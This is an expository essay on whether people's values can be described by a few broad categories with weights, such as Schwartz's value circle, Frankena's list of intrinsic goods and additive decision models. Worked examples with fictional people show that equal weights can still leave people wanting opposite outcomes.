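# Whether a few broad categories can describe human values, and whether people who weight them alike share values

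## What does it mean to describe someone's values by categories and weights?

Many accounts describe a person's values with a short list of broad categories and a weight for each. Psychologists build such lists to compare people and cultures, philosophers to work out what makes a life good, and decision analysts to choose between options that are good in different ways. The categories, such as achievement, security, pleasure, justice and novelty, are the same for everyone, but the weights vary, so one person may care more about achievement and another about security. If people's values differ only in these weights, two people with the same weights have the same values.

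Ines and Karl are fictional people who answer a questionnaire about how important various things are as guiding principles in their lives. Both rate achievement 6 out of 7, pleasure 4 and justice 6. Ines wants to finish a difficult string quartet, spends her free evenings cooking, and campaigns for a higher inheritance tax because she thinks justice requires that children start out equal. Karl wants to double the size of his haulage firm, would rather be on a motorbike than at a dinner table, and campaigns to abolish the same tax because he thinks justice lets people pass on what they earned. Each would probably be miserable living the other's life. Their ratings are equal, so the account above implies that they share values. That seems right in some sense, but it is hard to say which.

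A value is something a person treats as worth having, doing or promoting across many situations. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Because values hold across situations, a craving for coffee this afternoon doesn't count as one. An opinion about one tax isn't a value either. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, treats it as an attitude because it concerns a specific object, and values are more abstract.

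Achievement, pleasure and justice are value categories, broad headings that each cover many particular things. The quartet, the haulage firm and the two positions on inheritance tax are specifics, the activities, outcomes or policies a person favours within a category. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES makes much the same distinction. Its "broad values", which include justice, freedom and enjoyment, give context and meaning to "specific values", which are judgements about particular things in particular situations. A category weight is how much a category matters to someone, and a value profile is the full set of one person's weights.

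People also value things in two ways. Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains the difference through a series of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be that something is just good in itself, which means it has intrinsic value. The same thing can be good as a means and bad in itself, like a visit to the dentist, or good in both ways, as knowledge often is. Karl may want the bigger firm for the feat of building it or only for the money, and the questionnaire doesn't record which.

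### A philosopher's list and a psychologist's list

In *Ethics*, the American philosopher William Frankena listed the things that people have proposed as good in themselves. The list has eighteen entries: life, consciousness and activity; health and strength; pleasure; happiness; truth; knowledge; beauty; aesthetic experience; moral virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; the just distribution of goods and evils; harmony in one's own life; power and experiences of achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure and novelty; and good reputation. He lists happiness separately from pleasure, and considers it longer-lasting and more profound.

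Frankena concedes that the entries on his list overlap and that others could be added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the list conspicuously omits the worth that some people find in wilderness or animal species, but includes almost any philosopher's answer about what is good in itself. Frankena accepts each entry only on the condition that the good lies in experiencing it, so he counts knowing a truth as good in itself, but not a truth that nobody knows.

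Frankena comes close to the idea that people differ only in how they weight the same goods. He writes that even if everyone found every item on the list good to some extent, people would still rank the items differently. Some people's good life has more peace and security in it, and other people's has more adventure and novelty, although every life should have some of each. So he wants room for variety in conceptions of the good life, but not necessarily in the list of goods. He offers no numerical weights, because he thinks that some goods, such as contentment and beatitude, differ in kind and have no common measure, which rules out a purely quantitative calculus of intrinsic value.

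The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten categories of values, each with a central goal. His survey gives each category a numerical score based on several more specific items.

| Value | Central goal | Some survey items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, freedom, curious |
| Stimulation | An exciting life with novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |
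| Hedonism | One's own pleasure, including that of the senses | pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success through competence, as society judges it | successful, ambitious |
| Power | Prestige, and control of people and resources | wealth, authority |
| Security | A safe and stable society, safe relationships, a safe self | family security, social order |
| Conformity | Holding back what would harm others or break social norms | politeness, obedient |
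| Tradition | Accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often | helpful, honest, loyal |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | social justice, equality, protecting the environment |

The two lists resemble each other, but Frankena asks what it is rational to want for its own sake, while Schwartz asks what people in fact treat as important. Someone who cares nothing for beauty doesn't count against Frankena's list, because Frankena can reply that this person is missing something good. Schwartz has to record the indifference as a fact about that person's values.

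The same word can also name a whole category or a single item within one, and its meaning can vary. For Schwartz, achievement is a whole category, while pleasure is one of two items under hedonism and social justice is one of eight under universalism. Schwartz and Bardi add that their achievement category means meeting social standards and winning approval. Living up to one's own standards, which an earlier tradition in psychology called a "need for achievement", resembles self-direction in their scheme. If Ines wants the quartet to satisfy only herself, her 6 for "achievement" arguably belongs under self-direction.

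### Two meanings of "weight"

In Schwartz's survey, a weight is a rating. Respondents rate each item from 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), or −1 if it is opposed to their principles. A category's score is the average of the ratings on its items, which hides how a person rated each one. For example, rating social justice 7 and protecting the environment 3 adds as much to a person's universalism score as rating them 3 and 7.

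Raw scores need a correction before anyone compares profiles, because people use the scale differently. According to *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, some people rate only a few values highly and others rate most of them highly. One simple correction is to subtract each person's average rating from their scores. Someone who rates three categories 7, 5 and 6 then gets +1, −1 and 0, and so does someone who rates them 5, 3 and 4. The corrected profiles show priorities but remove the difference in overall ratings, which may reflect only a habit of giving high scores or a real difference in how much the two people care. The method also depends on self-report, and *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) raises the usual worries that people may not be able to judge explicitly what they value and may give answers that make them look good.

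Decision analysts mean something else by a weight. The British civil service's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, sets out the standard formula, an additive model in which an option's overall worth is the weighted sum of its scores:

$$V = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

Each $v$ is the option's score on one category, typically with 0 for the worst level under consideration and 100 for the best. The weights $w$ add up to 1. They are rates of trade-off, which set how much of one good makes up for losing some of another. To find the weights, the analyst asks how much a swing from worst to best on one category matters compared with a swing from worst to best on another. The answer depends on how far apart the worst and best levels are.

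Suppose a conservatory and a small seaside school both offer Ines a job. The conservatory would be slightly better for her composing, but the school would make her daily life far more pleasant, so she might give achievement a weight of 0.2 and pleasure 0.8. If the better job in each category scores 100 and the other 0, the conservatory totals 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 and the school totals 80, so she takes the school job. She can still rate achievement 6 and pleasure 4 on the questionnaire that evening without contradicting herself, because those ratings aren't about these two jobs.

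The Government Analysis Function rejects weights that rest only on how important a criterion sounds. For example, safety may get a very high weight because it sounds important, even when the options barely differ in safety. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, go further, arguing that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They also admit that the mistake is hard to correct, since their students say they understand swing weights and then drift back to rating importance.

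*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments comparing three ways of eliciting weights: direct ratings of importance, trade-off judgements and swing weights. In theory, an attribute should gain weight as the range of outcomes on it widens. Trade-off judgements and swing weights responded to the range, though less than the theory requires, while direct ratings did not respond at all. So even the better methods recover people's rates of trade-off only roughly.

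To a decision analyst, this insensitivity is simply an error. It may be closer to what Schwartz wants, since values in his sense hold across situations, and a rating that changed with every set of options would reflect the options instead. But he also wants the ratings to bear on choice. Schwartz (2022) holds that the trade-off among competing values guides attitudes and behaviour. Equal ratings don't guarantee equal trade-offs, so whether ratings track trade-offs has to be tested. "Ines and Karl weight achievement and pleasure equally" could mean that they gave the two values the same ratings. It could also mean that they would give up the same amount of one for the same amount of the other, which is a much stronger claim.

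### Three senses of sharing values

Like "weight", "sharing" is unclear. In one sense, people share values when they have the same profile. Researchers usually test this by correlating the profiles, and the correlation is high when two profiles rise and fall together across the categories. Ines and Karl share values in this sense.

Sharing values may instead mean ranking outcomes the same way, so that when two people compare two states of the world, both prefer the same one. Ines and Karl do not share values in this sense on inheritance tax, even though they have equal scores for justice. People with different profiles can also rank outcomes the same way. A voter who cares mostly about security and a voter who cares mostly about equality can put the candidates in the same order for different reasons.

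Two people can describe what they want in the same words and still want opposite outcomes, if an outcome is a state of the world. In the sixteenth century, Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted Milan. Each could have described his wish as "that I should have Milan", but Francis ranked French rule of the city above imperial rule, and Charles ranked it below. Similarly, ambitious people who all rate achievement 7 often want different outcomes when there is one job to fill, because each wants to get it.

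In the remaining sense, people share values when their aims can be satisfied together. Ines and Karl share values in this sense when she finishes her quartet and he buys lorries, even if neither cares about the other's project. Their aims for the tax conflict, because one wants the rate raised and the other wants it lowered.

These senses are only loosely related. If two people rank complete states of the world identically, the same state is best for both, and their aims cannot conflict. But people can have compatible aims without ranking states identically, as the quartet and the lorries show. Having the same profile guarantees neither a common ranking nor compatible aims. People who discuss shared values often infer from similar ratings that people will agree, or that they will live in peace, and each of those inferences needs its own argument.

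### The objection

The objection to describing people by categories and weights makes two claims.

One possibility is that the categories are too coarse. The weights a person gives them don't determine what that person wants within each category, as the example of Ines and Karl shows. The categories could be too coarse even if everyone regarded every item on the list as good.

The other claim is that some people disvalue an item on the list, meaning that they want less of it. A man who finds novelty unpleasant in itself, for example, might pay to have less of it. A small positive weight on novelty would imply that he wants some, and a weight of zero would imply that he is indifferent, so neither describes him. Analysts can reverse a scale when less is better, as they do with distance to a railway station, but reversing a scale that everyone shares would misdescribe his neighbour, who loves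 novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that one could presumably draw up a list of intrinsic evils to match Frankena's list of goods. A second shared list wouldn't solve the problem, because novelty would belong on the list of evils for the man and on the list of goods for his neighbour.

Each claim needs its own test because evidence for one may have no bearing on the other. Testing for coarseness means comparing people who give the categories the same weights, to see whether they still disagree over specifics and, if so, whether they disagree about ends or only about how to reach them. Finer categories might fix coarseness, but they wouldn't help describe the man who dislikes novelty, since splitting it into new food, new places and new ideas may only yield three things he wants less of. Testing for disvalue means finding people who reject the thing itself, and ruling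 out that they only dislike its drawbacks or care more about something that competes with it, as when someone avoids novelty only for security.

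## How many categories are needed, and how alike are people's weightings?

If ten categories are too coarse, researchers can use more, but psychologists have never agreed on how many. In the 1930s William McDougall proposed 13 instincts and Henry Murray proposed 44 "variables of personality". Abraham Maslow later described five kinds of need, and Raymond Cattell 16 drives. Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, mention 14 such schemes and find little consensus among them. They call Schwartz's work the most ambitious to date, which makes it a good example of how researchers arrive at a number.

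### How Schwartz arrived at ten

Schwartz modelled his survey on an earlier one by Milton Rokeach. Rokeach had collected value words from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from the vocabulary of personality traits, and dropped the near-duplicates. That left 36 values, and he doubted anyone could reduce the number further. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, began from theory instead. He named three requirements that every human group has to cope with: people have needs as biological organisms, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive and function. Values, on his account, are these requirements turned into conscious goals that people can talk about.

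Hedonism and stimulation come from the needs of the organism alone. Conformity comes from the other two requirements, because conversations and groups both go badly unless people hold back impulses that would hurt others. Security and benevolence draw on all three. The derivation is too loose to fix the number of categories at ten. An earlier version of the theory had seven, and the three requirements are also consistent with splitting security into personal and societal security, as Schwartz later did.

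Each category was then given survey items, with more for broad goals than for narrow ones. The survey had 56 items, 52 for the ten categories and four for a possible eleventh, spirituality (a later version has 57). Respondents first pick and rate the values that matter most and least to them, which anchors their use of the scale, and then rate the others.

Schwartz then calculated, separately for each sample of respondents, how strongly the ratings correlate for each of the 1,540 possible pairs of the 56 items. Two items correlate highly when people who rate one high also tend to rate the other high. A technique called smallest space analysis turns the correlations into a flat map on which each item is a point and items with higher correlations lie closer together. For example, "an exciting life" and "a varied life" are close together, and "detachment" is far from both.

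The map shows only points, and Schwartz drew the borders between regions himself. He looked for regions that held the items he had judged beforehand to express each category's goal. He counted a category as present if those items made up at least 70 per cent of the items in its region.

He also predicted where the regions would lie. Achievement should be far from benevolence, because someone who seeks personal success will often have less time for people who need help. Benevolence should be close to conformity, because both involve behaving in ways that one's close group approves of. Comparing every pair this way gives a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting values opposite. Broadly, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence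 (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement.

The 1994 paper covers 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, most of them schoolteachers and university students. The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the samples and the other opposition in 94. All ten categories had their own region in only 29 per cent of samples, and in another 39 per cent two of the ten merged. The categories that merged were usually neighbours on the circle, and Schwartz attributes most of the mixing to chance. He describes the borders as "conceptually convenient decisions" about where one fuzzy set ends and the next begins. The evidence for the two oppositions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for exactly ten categories.

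If the borders are a matter of convenience, researchers can draw more of them. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) compare the circle of values to a colour wheel, on which each colour shades into the next. Their refined version has 19 values:

| Original value | Values in the refined version |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Freedom of thought; freedom of action |
| Power | Control over people; control over resources |
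| Security | Personal safety; a stable society |
| Conformity | Obeying rules; not upsetting people |
| Benevolence | Caring for one's group; being dependable |
| Universalism | Equality and justice; nature; tolerance |
| Stimulation, hedonism, achievement, tradition | One value each, as before |
| No separate value before | Humility; face (protecting one's public image) |

The refinement gives social justice and protecting the environment separate scores. It still doesn't distinguish Ines's view on inheritance tax from Karl's opposing view, because both of them would place their view under equality and justice.

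### Testing the list for gaps

Schwartz invited local researchers to add values that mattered in their culture but were missing from the survey. According to Schwartz and Bardi, researchers in 18 countries added up to six values each, and the additions correlated with existing items that expressed the same goal. For example, chastity fell among the tradition values and cleverness among the achievement values. The 1994 paper, which covers the samples collected by then, reports one exception. Four items about good citizenship formed their own region between security and conformity for Polish teachers, though they fell within security for Polish students.

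When Schwartz removed all the items for one broad group of values and reran the analysis, an empty area regularly appeared on the map where they had been. The full survey left no large empty areas, which suggests that it doesn't miss any large part of the circle.

This test would be hard for an added item to fail, though. The categories divide up the whole circle, so nearly any new item lands in one of them, and a two-dimensional map has little room for a value that is unrelated to the rest. Schwartz accepts that nobody can test definitively whether the list is complete.

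He wanted a list of values that every culture recognises, but such a list can omit what some people care about most. He left out spirituality as unreliable across cultures because a spirituality region appeared in only 42 per cent of samples, even under a relaxed criterion. That is a good reason to leave it out of a survey that compares countries. But a Carmelite nun may care more about spirituality than about all ten of the other values, and her profile would have no score for it.

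### Other methods and other numbers

Schwartz chose items to fit his theory, which may have made the theory easier to confirm. Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019), in *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, started from the English vocabulary instead. Through an intensive rating process they found 1,060 words relevant to goals. In two studies, 1,026 people rated how committed they were to approaching or avoiding these goals, and a principal component analysis of the ratings gave four components that replicated: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention and tradition. Five further studies with 1,396 people supported the same four on a shorter scale. (A later study by some of the same researchers, Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues (2022), in *What is the "Opposite" of a Value?*, is about goals that most people find undesirable.)

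Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of ratings on which people differ most, then the sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. This can continue until there are as many of these sums, called components, as there are items, so the researcher must decide where to stop. De Raad and colleagues (2016), who compared value words in Dutch, German and Spanish, stopped at five.

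Chulef, Read and Walsh gave each participant 135 goals on index cards and asked which goals belonged together, not which ones the participant wanted. This produced 30 clusters. Talevich and colleagues, a team that includes Read and Walsh, later moved the task online and added motives that the first set had neglected, especially things people try to avoid, such as rejection and anxiety. In the new study, 489 people living in the United States sorted 161 motives. The more people put two motives in the same group, the more similar the researchers took those motives to be. A clustering program then joined similar motives into small clusters, and small clusters into larger ones, until they formed a tree.

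The number of categories in such a tree depends on where someone cuts across it. Talevich and colleagues tried various cuts and looked for clusters that made sense. After "a fair amount of discussion and debate", the three senior authors agreed on 44 clusters at the most specific level. The higher levels have 25, 14, 9 and 3 clusters. The three broadest are meaning, communion (relations with others) and agency (competence and success).

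Steven Reiss lists 16 basic desires and measures each with eight questionnaire items. The list includes power, curiosity and family, along with eating, physical exercise, vengeance and saving. Schwartz's definition of a value rules out bodily needs such as thirst, so his respondents' answers could not have produced a category for eating.

| Researchers | Material | Task | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
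| Schwartz | 56 values | Rate their importance | 10 |
| Schwartz and Cieciuch | 57 short descriptions of people | Rate how similar each person is to oneself | 19 |
| Wilkowski and colleagues | 1,060 goal words | Rate one's commitment to approaching or avoiding them | 4 |
| De Raad and colleagues | Value words in three languages | Rate them | 5 |
| Chulef, Read and Walsh | 135 goals | Sort by similarity | 30 |
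| Talevich and colleagues | 161 motives | Sort by similarity | 3, 9, 14, 25 or 44 |
| Reiss | 128 questionnaire items | Answer about oneself | 16 |

These results contradict one another less than the last column suggests. Some of the variation comes from the items, since a survey with no questions about food can't produce a category for food, and some comes from where the researchers stopped dividing categories. The results also depend on the task participants were given. Schwartz's circle is based on which goals the same people find important, and it places power opposite universalism because people who give one high priority tend to give the other low priority. The tree that Talevich and colleagues made is based on which goals seem alike, because the sorters were told to set their own values aside and group the goals by theme. It puts power and morality on separate branches but doesn't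 show them as opposites.

The result of a factor analysis also can't be read as a list of what people value, because the analysis works from correlations and so picks up only the ways in which people differ. Suppose everybody in a village rates honesty 7, while ratings of wealth and fame run from 1 to 7, and the villagers who want to be rich mostly want to be famous as well. The analysis will find one component, which combines wealth and fame, although a person can want to be rich without wanting to be famous. Honesty won't appear in it, although the villagers value honesty most. The component is a good summary of how the ratings vary together, but to learn what the villagers value one has to look at the ratings themselves.

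None of these studies could have discovered the number of human values, because the number each one reports is partly the researchers' choice. A study can still show whether a set of categories suits a purpose. Schwartz wants to compare people and countries, which requires his respondents to distinguish the categories and use the scale in the same way.

### Whether the scale works the same way everywhere

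The European Social Survey, a large survey that many researchers use for such comparisons, has room for only 21 items on values. Schwartz and Cieciuch report that this short version separates only seven of the ten values, so researchers have to merge some pairs of values into even broader categories.

Even when the categories are distinct, the same answer may not mean the same thing in two countries. Researchers check this by testing for measurement invariance, that is, whether a scale works alike in different groups. The usual model of how a person answers an item is

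$$x = \tau + \lambda \eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $\eta$ is how much the person really cares about the value behind the item. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises when the person cares more, $\tau$ is a baseline for the item, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. There are three levels of invariance:

- Configural invariance: the same items belong to the same values in every group.
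- Metric invariance: the loadings $\lambda$ are also equal across groups.
- Scalar invariance: the baselines $\tau$ are equal too.

Suppose that people in one country find it embarrassing to admit that they want money, so they all answer an item about wealth one point lower than they otherwise would. The item still belongs to power, and answers still rise as people care more about power, so configural and metric invariance hold. Scalar invariance fails because $\tau$ is lower in that country, for example 1 instead of 2. If $\lambda$ is 1 and there is no noise, an answer of 4 then means that $\eta$ is 3 in that country and 2 elsewhere, so two people can give the same answer but care about power to different degrees.

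Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire for the 19 values on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. Almost all the values passed the configural and metric tests. They hadn't expected scalar invariance, which researchers rarely establish with so many groups, and they warn that comparisons of average scores can be biased without it. They think metric invariance is enough to compare how groups rank their values. That seems too lenient, because the rankings depend on the averages. The embarrassed country in the example could rank power lower than other countries do even if its people care about power just as much.

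They also take metric invariance as support for the claim that the values mean the same thing in every group. But the test concerns how people's answers relate to one another, and two groups could pass it while thinking of quite different examples of the same value. The test also compares groups and needs many respondents in each. Ines and Karl have each filled in one questionnaire, so anyone who concludes from their equal scores that they care equally about justice has to assume that they use the scale the same way.

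### How alike people's priorities are

Even with these cautions, average ratings are strikingly similar across countries. Schwartz and Bardi compared ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, and checked the result against ratings from schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. In all three sets, benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle or just below it, followed by stimulation and tradition, with power last.

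Schwartz and Bardi measured agreement by correlating each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations in the same set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Correlations were lower for the African samples, with means of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In all the black African samples, conformity ranked first and self-direction was rated unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. Some of these samples gave unreliable data, which Schwartz and Bardi think partly explains the lower correlations, but they regard the different ordering as real.

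To check whether the common ranking only reflected the choice of items, the researchers randomly split the items for each value into two half-surveys, twenty times. After a correction for the shorter length, ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average, so other items would probably have given a similar order. Schwartz and Bardi also cite evidence against the idea that people everywhere claim to care about kindness because it sounds good. In Finland and Israel, people who like to present themselves favourably didn't rate values as more important than other people did. They tentatively suggest that the ranking is common because every society needs its members to cooperate and work, and has to leave them some room for their own desires, so parents and teachers encourage much the same priorities in most places.

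Two groups can differ in their values even when their average ratings are highly correlated. The teachers' and students' average ratings correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers care more about security and tradition, for instance, and students more about hedonism and stimulation.

Averages also hide how much individuals differ, so two countries can look nearly identical even when people within each are only moderately alike. Suppose each person's ratings are the sum of a pattern everyone shares and a personal departure from it, and that the two vary equally across the ten values. If the departures are unrelated, the ratings of two people picked at random will correlate at about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging over 200 people cuts the variance of the departures to 1/200 of what it was, so two national averages will correlate at about 1/(1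 + 1/200), or 0.995.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found that country accounts for 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in individuals' ratings of values. The rest is measurement error or differences between people in the same country, so nationality is a weak predictor of a person's priorities.

People also misjudge their compatriots' priorities. In a 2016 survey by the Common Cause Foundation, a British organisation that promotes compassionate values, most respondents rated compassionate values above selfish ones, but most also thought their fellow citizens were more selfish than those citizens' own ratings implied. Someone who thinks the people around them have different values may therefore be wrong.

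The common pattern also complicates comparisons between two individuals, because it makes almost everyone look somewhat alike. Asha and Ben are fictional respondents whose ratings on four values are as follows:

| | Benevolence | Achievement | Hedonism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pattern | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Asha | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Asha's and Ben's ratings correlate at 0.73 because both follow the common pattern of rating benevolence high and power low. Subtracting that pattern leaves 0, +1, −1, 0 for Asha and 0, −1, +1, 0 for Ben, a correlation of −1, so they depart from the pattern in opposite directions. The 0.73 is more useful for judging whether they could live under the same laws, and the −1 for judging whether they would enjoy the same holiday.

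### How rare identical profiles are

One argument for the variety of human values simply counts the possible profiles. If each of Reiss's 16 desires can have any of 20 strengths, there are

$$20^{16} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{20}$$

possible profiles, or roughly 80 billion for every person alive. If people were spread evenly over them, there would probably not be a single pair of people on Earth with the same profile. The expected number of such pairs is about 0.05. On this argument a short list can describe an enormous variety of people, and the case of two people with identical weights hardly ever arises.

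But people aren't spread evenly across the possible profiles. Many profiles, such as one with vengeance at the top and family at the bottom, are presumably very rare, and a common ranking like the one Schwartz and Bardi found concentrates people in a small fraction of them. The number of profiles also depends heavily on how many strengths each category can have. With three strengths (low, medium and high) there are 3<sup>16</sup> profiles, about 43 million, and an average of about 190 people would share each one. Twenty strengths are probably more than anyone can report reliably. A woman who rated her curiosity 13 out of 20 today might well rate it 14 next week, and her two profiles would then be different.

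Exact matches are therefore a poor standard. It is more useful to ask how close two profiles are, though the answer depends on the measure. Asha's and Ben's profiles are fairly close by ordinary correlation but opposite once the common pattern is removed. Compared value by value, their ratings differ by one point on average.

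## What do equal weights settle about what two people prefer?

Suppose that two people do have exactly the same profile, and that their weights are rates of trade-off rather than ratings. Any disagreement left between them must then come from somewhere other than the weights. In the additive model, a person's overall score for an option $x$ is

$$U(x) = \sum_k w_k u_k(x)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of category $k$ and $u_k(x)$ is how well the option serves that category, as this person sees it. Scores here run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. The function $u_k$ contains the person's within-category ranking, the order in which they place options by how well those options serve, say, achievement. The weights carry no information about it.

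Ana and Ben (a different Ben from the one above) are each looking for a hobby. Both weight achievement 0.5, pleasure 0.3 and justice 0.2. They score two of the hobbies on offer as follows:

| | Achievement (0.5) | Pleasure (0.3) | Justice (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: joining an orchestra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Ana: mountaineering | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Ben: joining an orchestra | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
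| Ben: mountaineering | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 |

Ana's total for the orchestra is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.84. She prefers the orchestra by a wide margin, and Ben prefers the mountains by the same margin.

No change of weights would make Ana and Ben prefer the same activity. For Ana, the orchestra is better than mountaineering on achievement and pleasure and no worse on justice, so it ranks higher under any weights that give achievement or pleasure a positive weight. For Ben, the same is true of mountaineering.

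Equal weights do settle how the two people trade one category against another. Both would be willing to give up 0.5 on pleasure to gain 0.3 on achievement, since each change is worth 0.15 overall. If a friend showed them each hobby's scores without naming the hobbies, and both accepted the scores as their own, they would choose the same set of scores.

Two people with the same weights also keep them in a compromise. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, show how a group can build a joint additive function as a weighted average of its members' functions. If Ana and Ben count equally, their joint weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But averaging their scores gives both hobbies the same scores, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, and the same total, 0.565, so the pair has no preference between the hobbies despite having definite weights.

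In Baucells and Sarin's general case, people differ in both their weights and their functions $u_k$. Everyone sharing the same functions and differing only in weights is a special case. Anyone who says that people's values differ only in weights is therefore assuming the special case.

To share the functions, two people need matching scales and factual beliefs as well as the same tastes. If Ana gives a 1 for achievement to performing a solo at a national concert hall and Ben gives a 1 to climbing the highest hill in his county, a weight of 0.5 covers very different amounts of achievement. Factual beliefs matter because people score an option by what they expect from it. Two voters may both judge a tax purely by how the poorest tenth of the population would fare, and still score it 0.9 and 0.2 because one expects employers to stay and the other expects them to leave.

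### Differences in weights and differences within categories

Most pairs of people disagree less completely than Ana and Ben, so it helps to measure agreement over many options. The additive model gives such a measure under some assumptions. Let the first person have weights $w_k$ and scores $a_k$, and the second have weights $v_k$ and scores $b_k$. Standardise each person's scores in each category to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the options, so that a weight applies to a typical difference between options instead of the swing from worst to best. Assume that scores in different categories are uncorrelated, both within each person and between the two. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the two people's scores within category $k$.

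The covariance of the two totals is the sum of $w_j v_k \,\text{cov}(a_j, b_k)$ over all pairs of categories. Every term with $j \neq k$ is zero, which leaves $\sum_k w_k v_k \rho_k$. By the same reasoning, the variances of the totals are $\sum_k w_k^2$ and $\sum_k v_k^2$. The correlation of the two people's overall scores is therefore

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k \rho_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

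When two people have the same weights, $r$ is an average of the $\rho_k$ in which each category counts in proportion to the square of its weight. If every $\rho_k$ is 0.3, $r$ is 0.3, whatever the shared weights are. If the $\rho_k$ differ, the heaviest category matters most. Under Ana and Ben's weights the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so achievement makes up about 66 per cent of the average. If two people with those weights agreed perfectly about pleasure and justice but their views of achievement were unrelated, their correlation would be only 0.34.

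Suppose two people agree perfectly within every category, but one weights the categories 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other weights them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation is (0.10 + 0.09 + 0.10)/0.38, or 0.76.

| Weights | Agreement within each category | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0.76 |
| Equal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reversed | 0.3 | 0.23 |

Reversing someone's priorities lowers the correlation by less than a quarter. Weights can't be negative, so two people who agree within categories still want more of everything on the list, only in different proportions. Agreement within a category, by contrast, can fall to zero, or below zero if one person wants less of what the other wants more of. For weights alone to lower the correlation to about 0.3, one person would have to put about 0.8 on achievement and 0.1 on justice, and the other the reverse, which gives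 0.26.

Suppose we draw two people's weights on ten categories at random, with every way of dividing up the total equally likely. If they agree perfectly within categories, their overall scores will still correlate at a little over 0.5 on average. If we instead draw their scores within categories at random, the average correlation is zero, even with identical weights. So here too, differences within categories can reduce agreement more than differences in weights can. Whether they do in practice depends on how large the $\rho_k$ are, and 0.3 is only an illustration.

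Psychologists have also found that useful predictions don't require exact weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes reports that formulas that weight every predictor equally still beat expert intuition at forecasting numerical outcomes, such as a student's later grades.

But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that categories are uncorrelated, which often fails for the options people deliberate about. People tend to discard options that are worse in every way, and among the rest, a gain in one category usually comes with a loss in another. Stillwell and Edwards showed that discarding these dominated options affects how sensitive the result is to the weights.

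Suppose, as an extreme case, that every gain in achievement brings an equal loss of pleasure, so that the pleasure scores are the achievement scores with the sign flipped. Two people agree on every score, but one weights achievement 0.6 and pleasure 0.4, and the other weights them 0.4 and 0.6. The formula would give 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, but the correlation is actually −1, because one person ranks the options by achievement and the other ranks them in the opposite order. So a small difference in weights may hardly affect how alike two people's tastes are in general, and still decide which of two good jobs each of them takes.

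### Why a weight needs a range

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, calls the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed because it names no amounts. Morton compares weights to exchange rates, which are useless to someone who doesn't know what a unit of each currency is. In the additive model, the unit is the distance from worst to best on each attribute.

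Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes experiments from *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* in which participants weighed salary against holiday in a set of jobs. Salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000. Holidays ran from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in the other.

Suppose someone values each day of holiday at $1,000. In the first version, the swing from worst to best is worth $10,000 for both salary and holiday, so the weights should be 0.5 each. In the second, the holiday swing is worth $20,000, so the same preferences should give weights of one third for salary and two thirds for holiday.

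Two people can also disagree despite giving equal weights. If one gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the narrow range of holidays and the other gives the same weights for the wide range, a day off is worth $1,000 to the first and $500 to the second.

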